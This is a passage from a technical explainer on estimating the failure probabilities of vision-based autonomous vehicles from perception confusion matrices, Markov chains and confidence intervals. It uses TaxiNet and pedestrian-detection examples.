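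The table's columns show that TaxiNet's "nose left" estimates are less reliable than its "nose right" estimates, even though the rows show higher accuracy on nose-left images. Of its 4,360 "nose left" estimates, only 2,010 were correct, or 46%, compared with 87% of its 1,165 "nose right" estimates. The large number of straight images explains part of this difference, but even if all three headings were equally common, the figures would be 70% and 96%. The high score on nose-left images therefore reflects a general leftward bias in TaxiNet's heading estimates, not simply better recognition of that heading. The same bias lowers its score on the other images.

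In the closed loop, that bias makes the modelled aircraft drift to the right, because an aircraft that seems to point left gets a right turn. Once the aircraft is on the right with its nose really pointing right, it is in the heading class where the network performs worst. From the far-right class with the nose to the right, the aircraft leaves the taxiway on the next move with probability 0.172, compared with 0.016 from the mirror-image state, far left with the nose to the left. Over the first ten moves, about 99% of the aircraft that leave the taxiway go off the right-hand edge, and about 91% of the aircraft that break the heading limit turn too far to the right.

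The position errors have the opposite bias, so none of this is obvious from the position table. TaxiNet reports a centred aircraft as right of the line 14.8% of the time and left of it 1.0% of the time, which by itself would produce too many left turns, but the heading errors have a stronger effect. Position also has the lower overall accuracy score, so someone who saw only the two overall scores might well have started by improving the position estimates.

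Păsăreanu and colleagues also suggest proving formally that some of the confusions with a count of zero can't occur. The network almost never confuses the two sides of the line, but this gives the aircraft only limited protection, because the network can send it the wrong way without mistaking the side. For example, an aircraft that is right of the line and pointing straight should turn left, but it turns right, further from the line, with probability 0.104. Only 0.001 of that comes from reports that it is left of the line. The rest comes from the report "centre, nose left", which is wrong by one class in each output.

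### What the calculation takes for granted

All these figures hold only if the test images for each true state are independent samples of the images the camera would capture in that state during operation, and if the distribution of those images stays fixed. If Boeing's images contain too few examples of wet taxiways or low sun, each row of the table averages over the wrong mix of conditions, and exact calculations from the table will not correct the error. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe relaxing these assumptions as challenging but important.

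Each time the chain multiplies two probabilities, it assumes that a mistake in one picture has no bearing on the next, once the aircraft's new class is known. The product in the two-move example, 0.2658 × 0.0368, is right only if this assumption holds. But the two pictures are taken moments apart on the same taxiway, in the same light, so a shadow that made the network report "centre, nose left" in the first may well do so again in the second. If that report were certain to repeat, the chance of breaking the heading limit by the second move would be about 0.26 instead of 0.01. The confusion matrix can't show how likely errors are to repeat, because it counts each image separately and doesn't record which errors follow which.

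## How is the method applied to object detection in cars?

An object detector in a car already outputs classes, such as "pedestrian" or "truck", whereas TaxiNet outputs numbers that an analyst has to group into classes before making a table. Developers routinely compute an object detector's confusion matrix, and in 2021 Badithela and colleagues used such a matrix to calculate how likely a car is to stop for a pedestrian.

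### The car and the crossing

The road in their example is a row of 65 cells, with a crossing at cell 57. The car's state is its cell $x$ and its speed $v$, a whole number of cells per step. In each step the car moves $v$ cells forward, and its speed then changes by at most one. At the crossing there is a pedestrian, some other object, or nothing, and this stays the same throughout the run. The car has three requirements:

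- if there is a pedestrian, stop in cell 56, just before the crossing;
- if there is no pedestrian, do not stop in cell 56;
- never stop in cells 1 to 55.

In temporal logic, with G for "always", the first requirement is

$$G\,\big(\text{ped} \rightarrow (x < 56 \;\lor\; (x = 56 \land v = 0))\big).$$

When there is a pedestrian, the car must always be either short of cell 56 or stopped in it. Read strictly, the formula also requires the car to stay there forever, but the paper calculates only the probability that it stops.

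The detector gives one report per step, and the controller treats the latest report as correct. If the report is "object", the car slows by one unit per step until its speed is 1. If the report is "nothing", the car speeds up by one unit per step until it reaches its maximum speed. If the report is "pedestrian", the car follows a braking plan from TuLiP, a program that builds controllers from temporal-logic requirements. The plan is guaranteed to work only if the reports are correct and there is enough road left.

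### From the detector's errors to a Markov chain

Badithela and colleagues chose these error rates for illustration:

| True situation | Reported pedestrian | Reported object | Reported nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The algorithm turns these rates into a Markov chain. For example, suppose there is a pedestrian and the car is in cell 1 at its maximum speed of 10. The reports "pedestrian" and "object" both make it brake, so it moves to cell 11 and slows to speed 9 with probability 12/15. With probability 3/15, it moves to cell 11 but stays at speed 10. In cell 55 at speed 1, however, "pedestrian" makes the car stop in cell 56, while "object" lets it continue at speed 1.

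The algorithm builds a separate chain for each true situation, since the situation never changes during a run. An analyst who knows how common each situation is can average the results.

A short proof shows that the chain gives the right probability. In the modelled system, the detector's errors are the only source of chance. The probability of each move is the sum of the table entries for the reports that cause it, and the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its moves. The algorithm uses the same sums as the chain's transition probabilities, so the system and the chain have the same runs with the same probabilities. The probabilities of the runs that satisfy the formula therefore add up to the same total in both. The proof applies to the modelled car, in which successive errors are independent.

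### Speed, precision and recall

From cell 1 at speed 10, the car can only just stop in time. Slowing by one unit per step takes it 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells, exactly to cell 56, so it must brake on all ten steps. On the first nine, a report of "object" is as good as "pedestrian". On the tenth, only "pedestrian" will do. The probability of stopping is therefore

$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^{9} \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.0895.$$

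A car with a maximum speed of 1 can stop in a single step, so only the report it receives in cell 55 matters. It stops for the pedestrian with probability 10/15, or two times in three, compared with one time in eleven for the faster car with the same detector.

Badithela and colleagues used the model checker Storm to compute the cases in between, for maximum speeds from 1 to 10. The probability of stopping fell as the starting speed increased, except for a slight rise between starting speeds of 9 and 10, because a car with only just enough road to stop benefits from every mistaken report of "object". For a car that started at speed 1, any maximum speed from 3 upwards gave the same result, because the car could only get much faster through a series of "nothing" reports, which is unlikely with a pedestrian present.

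A higher maximum speed, by contrast, makes the car more likely to meet the second requirement, because a slow car can stop wrongly after one false report of a pedestrian, while a fast car needs several. With an object at the crossing and a maximum speed of 1, the car correctly drives on with probability 13/15.

The two requirements also depend on different strengths in a detector. *Recall* is the share of real pedestrians that the detector reports as pedestrians, and *precision* is the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct. Raising one usually lowers the other, and developers tend to favour recall for driving. Badithela and colleagues wrote a formula that turns any pair of recall and precision values into a full table, assuming that the three situations are equally common. At a maximum speed of 5, pairs with higher recall and lower precision made the car more likely to stop for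 a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop for no reason.

Here are two invented detectors with tables from that formula. The probabilities follow from the same reasoning as above.

| | High recall | High precision |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average accuracy over the three situations | 67% | 72% |
| Stops for a pedestrian, maximum speed 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
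| Stops for a pedestrian, starting at speed 10 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Drives past an object, maximum speed 1 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

The detector with the better average accuracy makes the car more dangerous to pedestrians, and at high speed the difference is sevenfold. Its average is higher because it does better on objects and empty crossings. But recall can't be the only goal either, because a detector that always reported a pedestrian would have perfect recall and make the car stop at every crossing. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising either measure alone can't satisfy all the requirements.

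### Labels that match the requirement

An ordinary confusion matrix for object detection counts every object, including many that do not affect the car. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) proposes two changes to the matrix.

The first change is to label the confusion matrix with the propositions on which the controller acts. Suppose four pedestrians are waiting 8 m ahead and the detector finds one of them. The ordinary matrix records one success and three misses, although the car stops for one pedestrian as it would for four. The proposition-labelled matrix records only whether "there is a pedestrian" and "there is an obstacle" are true and whether the detector reported them. Each image has one of four true labels (pedestrian, obstacle, both or neither), and the image with four pedestrians counts as a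 single success. Mistaking a truck for a bus no longer counts as an error, since both are obstacles.

A planner that treats cyclists or traffic cones differently needs a proposition for each. Each added proposition doubles the number of labels, so five propositions would require 32 labels.

### A separate table for each distance

The second change is a separate table for each range of distances. For example, a hypothetical detector might find 90% of nearby pedestrians and 30% of distant ones. If it is tested on equal numbers of both, a single table gives a recall of 60%. This is too pessimistic for a slow car, because its last report decides the outcome, and recall at that distance is 90%. But it is too optimistic for a fast car that needs one correct report from far away and another from close by. The single table gives a 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 chance that both are correct, while the separate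 tables give 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

In the Markov chain, the car's position determines which table applies to each move. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* addresses the same problem by instead scoring a detector on how its detections affect the driving. This score also weights detections by their distance from the car, although it wasn't designed to.

### Results on real driving data

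Badithela and colleagues tested both changes with YOLOv3, an image detector. They ran it on front-camera images from the first 85 scenes of nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and has 40 annotated images. They divided distances up to 100 m into 10 m ranges. In an earlier version of the work, *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2022) reported that building a Markov chain took about 0.1 seconds.

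The results for the nearest 10 m depend on what the table counts:

| What the table counts | True label | Number | Reported correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Pedestrian | 152 | 20% |
| | Obstacle | 830 | 20% |
| Images | Pedestrian only | 81 | 27% |
| | Obstacle only | 468 | 34% |
| | Both | 20 | 0% |

The detector missed 121 of the 152 pedestrians within 10 m, recognising only 20%. At a maximum speed of 1, the car's probability of meeting its requirements was also about 20%, because a car that slow depends on the detector's last output. The probability fell further at higher speeds. Badithela and colleagues say the probability was low because the detector used a single camera and was trained on images from a different collection (MS COCO), and because the model did not track objects from one image to the next.

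At low speeds, using a separate table for each distance roughly doubled the probability compared with using a single table. Proposition labels also raised it. The paper doesn't quantify this second increase, but the counts within 10 m suggest a rise from about 20% to 27% for a slow car approaching a pedestrian.

These tables can't show the trade-off between precision and recall, because Badithela and colleagues left out detections that matched no annotated object, reasoning that unannotated objects were irrelevant to the evaluation. All 2,722 images with nothing annotated within 10 m therefore count as correct, and the modelled car never stops at an empty crossing, even if the detector sometimes reported a pedestrian where there was none.

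The printed requirement is also weaker than in 2021. It requires the car to be stationary whenever it is in the cell before the crossing, so a fast car could satisfy it by jumping over that cell in one step. This can't happen at a maximum speed of 1, so it doesn't affect the 20%. The reported probabilities fell as speed rose, which suggests the computation did not count such jumps as successes.

### A better detector

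Badithela (2024), in *Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis, repeated the analysis with PointPillars, a detector that uses lidar (distance measurements by laser) instead of camera images. The data were 6,019 lidar scans from nuScenes. The counts in the chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* give these rates of correct detection:

| Distance | Pedestrians | Obstacles |
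|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 64% | 90% |
| 11 to 20 m | 66% | 86% |
| 21 to 30 m | 62% | 77% |
| 31 to 40 m | 60% | 69% |
| 41 to 50 m | no data | 62% |
| All distances | 63% | 76% |

Distance hardly matters for pedestrians here, so a slow car would gain almost nothing from separate tables for different distances. The doubling in 2023 depended on the detector and the data.

Badithela also found a problem with proposition labels. A lidar sensor scans in all directions, so "there is a pedestrian within 10 m" may be true because of someone behind the car. If the detector finds that person and misses the one on the crossing, the table counts this as a success. Badithela therefore divided each distance range into patches about 2.5 m wide, roughly the width of a car, and evaluated the propositions separately in each patch. Within 10 m, the rate of correct reports for "pedestrian only" was 72% without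 patches and 65% with them, compared with 64% when every pedestrian counted separately. Most of the apparent gain from proposition labels therefore disappeared when a detection had to be in the right patch.

Badithela also worked backwards from a desired level of safety to the recall it would require. Sampling many possible tables gave a lower bound on the probability $P$ of behaving correctly when a pedestrian is present, in terms of the recall $r$:

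$$P \ge 1.58\,r - 0.622.$$

One unit of distance from the crossing, the target probability was 0.891, which requires a recall of about 0.957, but PointPillars found only 64% of pedestrians within 10 m. The bound is of little use for stricter targets because even perfect recall guarantees a probability of only 0.958, and the thesis notes that safety-critical applications often require between $1-10^{-6}$ and $1-10^{-9}$. In a separate test with randomly generated tables, the computed probability approached 1 only when recall was above 99%.

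### Missing checks and simplifications

Badithela writes at the start of the chapter that simulation validated these probabilities. However, the results in the chapter all come from the Markov chains. There is no count of simulated runs to compare with the predictions, so nobody can judge from it how closely the two agree. The thesis's final chapter, *Concluding Remarks*, leaves validation on hardware to future work, along with the question of which table gives the tightest guarantee. (*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* later tested this kind of estimate on a simulated emergency-braking system.)

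Without such a comparison, a higher probability is hard to interpret. Badithela and colleagues describe the new tables as less conservative, meaning less pessimistic, because they give higher probabilities. But a table can also give a higher probability because it leaves out dangerous mistakes, as happened with the proposition labels before the thesis introduced patches.

The scene is much simpler than a real street. The pedestrian never moves, the car has a map showing exactly where the crossing is, and it can determine at least roughly whether a detected object is on the crossing. The model accounts for errors in detecting and classifying an object but not in locating it. Badithela and colleagues say these assumptions could be relaxed with models in which the car has only partial information about its surroundings. The probabilities also apply only to scenes like those in the evaluation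 data.

The lack of tracking probably matters most at low speed. A car travelling at speed 1 receives dozens of reports on its way to the crossing, but the modelled controller uses only the last one. If it stopped the car when any of the last five reports was "pedestrian", a car whose detector has 20% recall would stop for a pedestrian 67% of the time, assuming the detector's misses were independent. They probably aren't, so the real gain would be smaller. The rule would also make the car stop more often when no pedestrian is there.

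## When does the abstract model give the true probability?

Even if a developer had unlimited test images and every entry in the perception table were exact, the computed error probability could still be wrong. The table has one row per class, but a real vehicle is always at a particular point inside the class, with a particular history behind it. The model ignores both. It gives the true probability if

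- the network has the same error rates at every point in a class,
- each command takes the vehicle from every point in a class to the same next class, and
- given the true class, earlier errors do not change the probability of the next one.

Păsăreanu and colleagues build the condition on error rates into their model, where the distribution of images depends only on the discrete state. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* acknowledges that dividing the state into classes can introduce inaccuracies, and rules them out by assuming that estimates depend only on the class and the environmental condition. One of its case studies, a simulated model race car, fits this assumption by design, because all the simulated lidar readings came from positions close to grid points. A real car would also drive between those points.

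### Merging the states of a Markov chain

The conditions on error rates and next classes are a case of *lumpability*. A Markov chain is lumpable if merging its states into groups produces another Markov chain. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the exact condition, which *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates. For any two groups A and B, every state in A must have the same probability of moving into B.

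Their example is the weather in the Land of Oz, where each day is nice, rainy or snowy. Rain and snow can merge into "bad weather", because a nice day follows either of them with probability 1/4. Nice and rainy days can't merge, because snow follows a nice day with probability 1/2 but a rainy day with probability 1/4.

Merging states usually destroys the Markov property, according to *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024). *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) explains that if Kemeny and Snell's condition fails, the merged process is not a Markov chain for at least some starting distributions. It may still be a Markov chain for others, a case that *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* defines as weak lumpability.

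To apply this to a vehicle, imagine recording its position to the millimetre, so that there are finitely many positions but far more than any table could cover. If the images are independent given the position, the positions form a Markov chain, and the classes are groups of its states. With the controller $g$ and dynamics $f$ as before, the probability of moving from position $x$ into class $B$ is

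$$\Pr[x \to B] = \sum_{y} \alpha(x,y)\,\big[\,f(x,g(y)) \in B\,\big].$$

This must have the same value for every $x$ in a class. It does if neither the error rates $\alpha(x,y)$ nor the next class varies within the class. A slightly weaker condition is enough, because the rates of errors that lead to the same command can vary as long as their total stays the same.

The movement rules written for TaxiNet meet the condition on next classes, because a sideways shift of exactly 3.2 m takes every point of a 3.2 m class into the next one. But a real aircraft's sideways shift depends on its exact heading. When it rolls 10 m, it shifts 2.1 m if its nose points 12 degrees to the right and 5.6 m if its nose points 34 degrees to the right, yet both headings belong to the "nose right" class. An aircraft that starts in the centre class could therefore still be there afterwards or already be far right,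 depending on its exact heading and starting position.

Grouping positions into classes can cause errors even when perception is perfect. Suppose an aircraft drifts steadily to the right by 0.4 m per step and takes eight steps to cross a class. A model that tracks only the class would move it to the next one with probability 1/8 at each step. This model gives a probability of 0.08 that the aircraft crosses two class boundaries within four steps, which is impossible because it moves only 1.6 m, half the width of a class. Within 16 steps, the model gives a probability of 0.61, although the aircraft moves 6.4 m and is certain to cross two boundaries. The model is therefore too pessimistic over the short horizon and too optimistic over the longer one.

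### When error rates vary within a class

Suppose a shadow covers the right half of a class, and the network is wrong 2% of the time in the left half and 40% of the time in the right. If the test images come evenly from both halves, the table will contain an error rate of 0.21. More images from the same mix will only confirm this figure. But if the vehicle spends 90% of its time in the right half, the rate it experiences is

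$$0.1 \times 0.02 + 0.9 \times 0.40 = 0.362.$$

How much time a vehicle spends at each position within a class depends on its behaviour. Under proportional control, for example, a network with a constant 1 m bias to the right would keep the aircraft in the left half of the centre class, while a different controller might keep it elsewhere. An engineer who changes the steering logic can therefore keep the old perception table only if error rates are roughly constant within each class.

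Recording the test images during closed-loop runs would give the right average error rate for the controller used in those runs, but the model would still not be exact. If the vehicle stays in the same half for five frames, the probability of five errors in a row is 0.0092, compared with 0.0062 for independent errors at a rate of 0.362. An analyst can also replace the single rate with a range, such as 0.02 to 0.40, and accept a less precise answer.

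### A bound that depends on the width of the classes

Cutting the class at the edge of the shadow would solve this particular problem. For continuous random processes in general, there is a known limit on the error that comes from dividing the state space into cells. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate (2014), in *FAUST²*, present a tool that picks one representative point in each cell, computes the probability of moving from there into every other cell, and exports the resulting Markov chain to a model checker such as PRISM. If $p$ is the true probability of staying safe for $N$ steps and $\hat p$ is the probability in the finite model, then

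$$|p - \hat p| \le N\,h\,\delta\,V.$$

Here $\delta$ is the diameter of the largest cell and $V$ is the volume of the state space. The constant $h$ measures smoothness. If $t(x' \mid x)$ is the probability density of the next state $x'$ given the present state $x$, then $h$ must satisfy

$$|t(x' \mid x_1) - t(x' \mid x_2)| \le h\,\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

for all $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x'$. The bound follows in two steps. Two points in the same cell are at most $\delta$ apart, so their densities differ by at most $h\delta$ anywhere, and adding this up over the whole state space gives at most $h\delta V$ for one step. Each further step can add the same amount again. The argument also works if the model uses an average over the cell, as a perception table does, instead of a representative point.

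The bound guarantees that the abstract model's probability approaches the true one as the classes get narrower, but it can be very loose. In an invented example, an aircraft is on a taxiway 16 m wide, and its sideways position changes at each move by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 m. Then $h$ is about 0.242 per square metre. For 29 moves and classes 3.2 m wide, the bound is 359, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the classes would have to be 0.09 mm wide. There would be about 180,000 of them, and nobody could collect enough test images to estimate the probabilities for them all.

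*Efficiency through Uncertainty* (2019) describes this problem for such abstractions in general, where conservative bounds force very fine grids and the number of states explodes. It instead keeps a coarser grid and represents the error as uncertainty in the transition probabilities. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and colleagues also give a version of the bound with a separate constant for each pair of cells, so their tool can refine the grid only where the error is large.

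The bound grows as the noise decreases. In the example, a standard deviation of 0.1 m would make $h$ a hundred times larger, and the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) points out that the bound goes to infinity as the noise goes to zero. The movement rules for TaxiNet contain no noise. From a given position, the aircraft can move only to three points, one for each command, so the next position has no density and the bound doesn't apply. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and colleagues left discontinuous and degenerate processes of this kind to future work.

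Adding realistic noise to the movement would give the process a density, but the analyst would still need to know $h$, which depends partly on how fast the probability of each command changes as the vehicle moves. That rate depends on the camera and the network, neither of which has a usable formula. Tests at a finite number of positions can suggest that error rates change slowly, but they can't rule out a sudden change between two tested positions. A limit on how strongly the network reacts to each pixel would not rule one out either, because moving the camera a few centimetres can change thousands of pixels at once.

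At the edge of a shadow, the error rate may jump from 0.02 to 0.40 over a tiny distance, in which case no value of $h$ is useful for that class. The version with separate constants would allow a class boundary along the edge, but the shadow that Fremont and colleagues found moved across the picture during the afternoon.

### Errors that come in runs

The remaining condition is about time. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) makes the usual assumption explicit by redrawing the environment from a fixed distribution at every step, so a shadow present in one frame may be gone in the next. But Motro and Ghosh (2019) observe in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that in the real world, detections at nearby moments are highly correlated, mainly because they depend on lasting features of the object and its surroundings.

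A confusion matrix can't distinguish between two hypothetical detectors that both miss a pedestrian in 10% of frames but differ in when they miss. One misses at random. The other misses again 80% of the time after a miss, and only 2.2% of the time after a detection.

| | Independent misses | Persistent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Miss in a given frame | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expected misses in 100 frames | 10 | 10 |
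| Average length of a gap | 1.1 frames | 5 frames |
| Five given frames all missed | 0.00001 | 0.041 |
| Five given frames all detected | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Expected gaps of five frames or more in 100 frames | 0.0009 | 0.8 |

The probability of five misses in a row is $0.1^5$ for the first detector and $0.1 \times 0.8^4$ for the second, about 4,000 times higher.

The first two rows are the same for both detectors because an average doesn't depend on the order of the errors. The same is true of any outcome that depends on a single report. The slowest car in the pedestrian example of Badithela and colleagues, which acts only on its last report, stops with probability 10/15 however persistent the errors are. (In a closed loop, even the expected number of errors can change if errors move the vehicle to places where the network does worse.)

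Persistence can raise or lower any probability that depends on a combination of reports. The car that starts at speed 10 and must brake on all ten steps stops with probability 9% if errors are independent. If the detector instead repeated its first report for the whole approach, the car would stop in 10/15 of cases, or 67%. Persistence has the opposite effect on a car that stops if any of its last five reports is "pedestrian". With a recall of 20%, complete persistence lowers that car's probability of stopping from 67% to 20%. Assuming independence therefore overstates safety when one correct report is enough, and understates it when every report must be correct. TaxiNet's heading limit is an example of the first case, because one correct estimate between two wrong turns may keep the aircraft within the limit.

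### Evidence from driving simulations

*Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the length of gaps in detection matters. The researchers connected the open-source driving software Apollo to a simulator and replaced its sensors and perception with a *perception error model*, which takes the true surroundings and returns a faulty version of them. A Markov chain with two states, detected and not detected, determined when the model omitted the vehicle ahead. The researchers separately varied the share of time the vehicle was detected and the average time before the chain changed state, the latter up to 10 seconds.

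The simulated car approached a vehicle travelling at 7, 10 or 15 m/s and followed it to a red traffic light. More frequent detection reduced collisions only up to a detection frequency of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. The car could avoid a collision even when it rarely detected the vehicle ahead, as long as each gap was short.

In a test with a pedestrian crossing the road, by contrast, frequent brief errors were the dangerous ones. The car detected the pedestrian in every frame, but with some probability it treated the detection as a new object. As this probability approached one half, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, failed to predict the pedestrian's path and did not brake. Both results depend on how Apollo uses its detections, and the researchers set the error patterns by hand instead of measuring them on a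 real detector.

In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) learned the patterns from data by fitting a separate Markov chain of detections for each condition, using Apollo and the nuScenes recordings. They applied the method to cameras, lidar and a combination of the two. They also reviewed other error models with memory, including recurrent neural networks and hidden Markov models. Most of these were built on private data, which prevents direct comparison.

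### Which causes persist

Whether errors repeat depends on what causes them. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) discusses a car that misjudges the position of an oncoming car while waiting to turn left. It treats the errors in successive frames as independent if rain or snow disturbs the measurement, but not if the oncoming car's surface reflects badly, because that problem will still be there in the next frame.

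Their main example shows how much depends on this distinction. A car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, with a lidar detector that reports ten times a second. A tracking program remembers the stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. In the worst case, a further five frames without braking then make a collision unavoidable, so a crash requires at least 14 misses during an approach of at most 55 frames. In recorded driving, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 uncrowded frames, which the researchers raised to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. Treating misses as independent, they calculated

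$$\sum_{l=14}^{55} \binom{55}{l}\, 0.067^{\,l}\, (1-0.067)^{55-l} \approx 0.0000115.$$

Salay and colleagues present this as an upper bound, but it is one only if misses are independent. If the 6.7% miss rate came entirely from unusual cars that the detector never recognises, the probability of 14 misses would be 0.067, nearly 6,000 times higher. Without assumptions about dependence, we can conclude only that the probability is at most 0.26, because an average of 3.7 misses per approach allows 14 misses in at most about a quarter of approaches. They acknowledge in their conclusion that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it every time after that, and that such cars need a separate formula.

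### Putting memory into the model

An analyst can restore some of the lost history by adding it to the state. For a detector that either detects a pedestrian or doesn't, it may be enough to record whether the last frame was a miss. The table then has two miss rates per class instead of one, such as the 80% and 2.2% above.

Adding the previous report to the state would take more data for TaxiNet. The number of entries in a joint table would rise from 225 to 3,375, leaving about three test images per entry. Recording only whether the previous report was correct would give 450 entries, with about 25 images each. The images would also have to be consecutive frames from real or simulated runs.

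A model with a short memory is also inaccurate when the cause of a miss persists. Suppose the detector never sees 5% of pedestrians and misses the others at random 5.3% of the time, for a total miss rate of 10%. After a miss, the next frame is a miss 53% of the time. A model that uses only the last frame gives a probability of 0.00002 for 14 misses in a row, but the true value is 0.05, because the detector misses the same 5% of pedestrians in every frame. A longer memory would help, but it makes the model larger. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) notes that a merged process rarely becomes exactly Markov after adding a fixed number of past steps.

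It is better to model a lasting cause directly, as a hidden condition that changes slowly or not at all. Motro and Ghosh did this by giving each object in their tracking program a yes-or-no variable for whether the detector can currently see it. In one recording, the program had followed a car for some time when the lidar detector lost it for three time steps, probably because the car was distant and its black surfaces absorbed the laser light. If the program had assumed independent misses at a rate of 5%, its probability that the car still existed would have fallen to 0.11. With the extra variable, the probability was 0.875, and the car did reappear. The change improved tracking with all three detectors they tested.

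A verification model can include a condition such as lighting as a variable, even though the controller never observes it. The condition affects which perception table applies, while the controller still receives only the estimates. But the analyst has to identify the condition, label the test images with it, and estimate how often it occurs and how long it lasts. Each table is also based on only a share of the images, and any dependence within a condition remains.

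If nobody knows how long a condition lasts, the analyst can use a Markov decision process and leave its duration to the worst-case choice. This avoids inventing a probability, but it can be very pessimistic. For the persistent detector above, a model that allows any miss rate up to 80% in every frame gives a worst-case probability of $0.8^5 = 0.33$ for five misses in a row, eight times the true value of 0.041, because it leaves out the detector's overall miss rate of 10%. If the model also allows a condition in which the detector sees nothing, that probability rises to 1. The analyst can restrict the choice, for example by fixing the condition for a whole run, but then has to justify a claim about how long such conditions last.

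## How can limited data and coarse classes be allowed for?

A perception table can be wrong even if the test images come from the right conditions. Each entry is an estimate from a limited number of images, and each row averages over positions where the network may perform differently. Researchers deal with both problems by replacing each probability with a range and computing the worst result the ranges permit. Standard statistical methods give the ranges for limited data, but the ranges for variation within a class need an extra assumption that is much harder to check.

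### Errors that never appeared

TaxiNet never reported "nose right" in the 2,101 test images with the nose to the left, so Păsăreanu and colleagues give that mistake a probability of zero. But if it really happened once in 1,000 images, a test of this size would still miss it 12% of the time. To find the highest rate that the data leave plausible, take the rate $u$ at which 2,101 images would contain no such error only 5% of the time:

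$$(1-u)^{2101} = 0.05, \qquad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/2101} \approx 0.0014.$$

This is the one-sided 95% upper limit, about 0.14%, or one image in 700. For $n$ images without an error, the limit is close to $3/n$. To lower the limit to one in a million, a developer would need about three million nose-left images, none of them classified as "nose right".

The correction hardly changes the risk for the modelled aircraft, because nearly all of it comes from TaxiNet's common errors. With an error rate of 0.14%, an aircraft that has turned left by mistake would break the heading limit on its next move with probability 0.0009 instead of 0.00004. But few aircraft get into that position, so the probability of breaking the limit by the second move only rises from 0.0098 to 0.0099.

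A better network could be in the opposite situation. Its only dangerous error might never appear in 2,101 images, even if the vehicle would crash as soon as that error occurred. The table would then give an error probability of zero over any number of steps. If the true rate were 0.14%, the vehicle would have a 4% chance of crashing within 29 steps.

### A range for every entry

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* is the usual choice for errors that did appear. If $k$ of $n$ images produced a certain output, the upper end of the interval is the rate at which $k$ or fewer such outputs would occur with probability $\delta/2$. The lower end is the rate at which $k$ or more would occur with the same probability. Setting $\delta = 0.05$ gives a 95% interval. TaxiNet classified 2,139 of 7,035 straight-heading images as "nose left", which gives an interval of 0.293 to 0.315 for that error rate. It classified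 101 of 398 far-left images correctly, which gives an interval of 0.21 to 0.30.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* uses the Clopper–Pearson interval rather than the narrower Wilson interval because it reaches the stated confidence for every sample size. Wilson intervals can fall short of it, especially when the rate is near 0 or 1, as it is for rare errors. Clopper–Pearson is still much tighter than some other intervals with the same guarantee. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that it always lies inside the Hoeffding interval, which does not take into account how close the rate is to zero. For no errors in 2,101 images, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval is 0.18% with Clopper–Pearson and 3.0% with Hoeffding.

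Each 95% interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true rate, and TaxiNet's two tables have 34 entries, so one or two of the intervals may well be wrong. Dividing the 5% equally among the entries keeps the chance that any interval is wrong to at most 5%, because that chance is never more than the sum of the separate chances, however the failures are related. The intervals become wider, but for the error that never appeared, the upper limit rises only from 0.18% to 0.34%.

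Separate ranges also leave out some of the information in the data. For example, TaxiNet's output was never "left" or "far left" for the 629 far-right images. Because neither error appeared, the one-sided upper limit is 0.48% for each error and also for the two combined. But two separate ranges would allow both errors to reach 0.48% at once, for a total of 0.95%.

### Three moves in two hours

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the error probability itself using FACT, a model checker that Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson (2016) presented in *FACT*. It takes four inputs:

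- a Markov chain with a letter in place of each estimated probability,
- a property, such as "the aircraft eventually breaks the heading limit",
- an error level $\delta$, and
- the counts from the confusion matrix.

The output is a range that contains the true probability of the property with confidence $1-\delta$, as long as the rest of the model is right.

*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) explains the calculation. FACT computes a confidence interval for each unknown probability and derives an algebraic formula for the property in terms of those probabilities. It then finds the lowest and highest values the formula can take within the intervals.

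A small part of the TaxiNet model shows how this works. Nearly all the danger in the first two moves comes from an aircraft that receives the report "centre, nose left" twice, first when it is on the line and pointing straight, and then when it is right of the line with its nose to the right. The formula for this route is a product of four table entries. With the allowance of 5% divided among them, the intervals are:

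| True class | Report | Count | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Centre | 3,440 of 4,084 | 0.842 | 0.827 to 0.856 |
| Straight | Nose left | 2,139 of 7,035 | 0.304 | 0.290 to 0.318 |
| Right | Centre | 1,119 of 3,304 | 0.339 | 0.318 to 0.360 |
| Nose right | Nose left | 211 of 1,972 | 0.107 | 0.091 to 0.126 |

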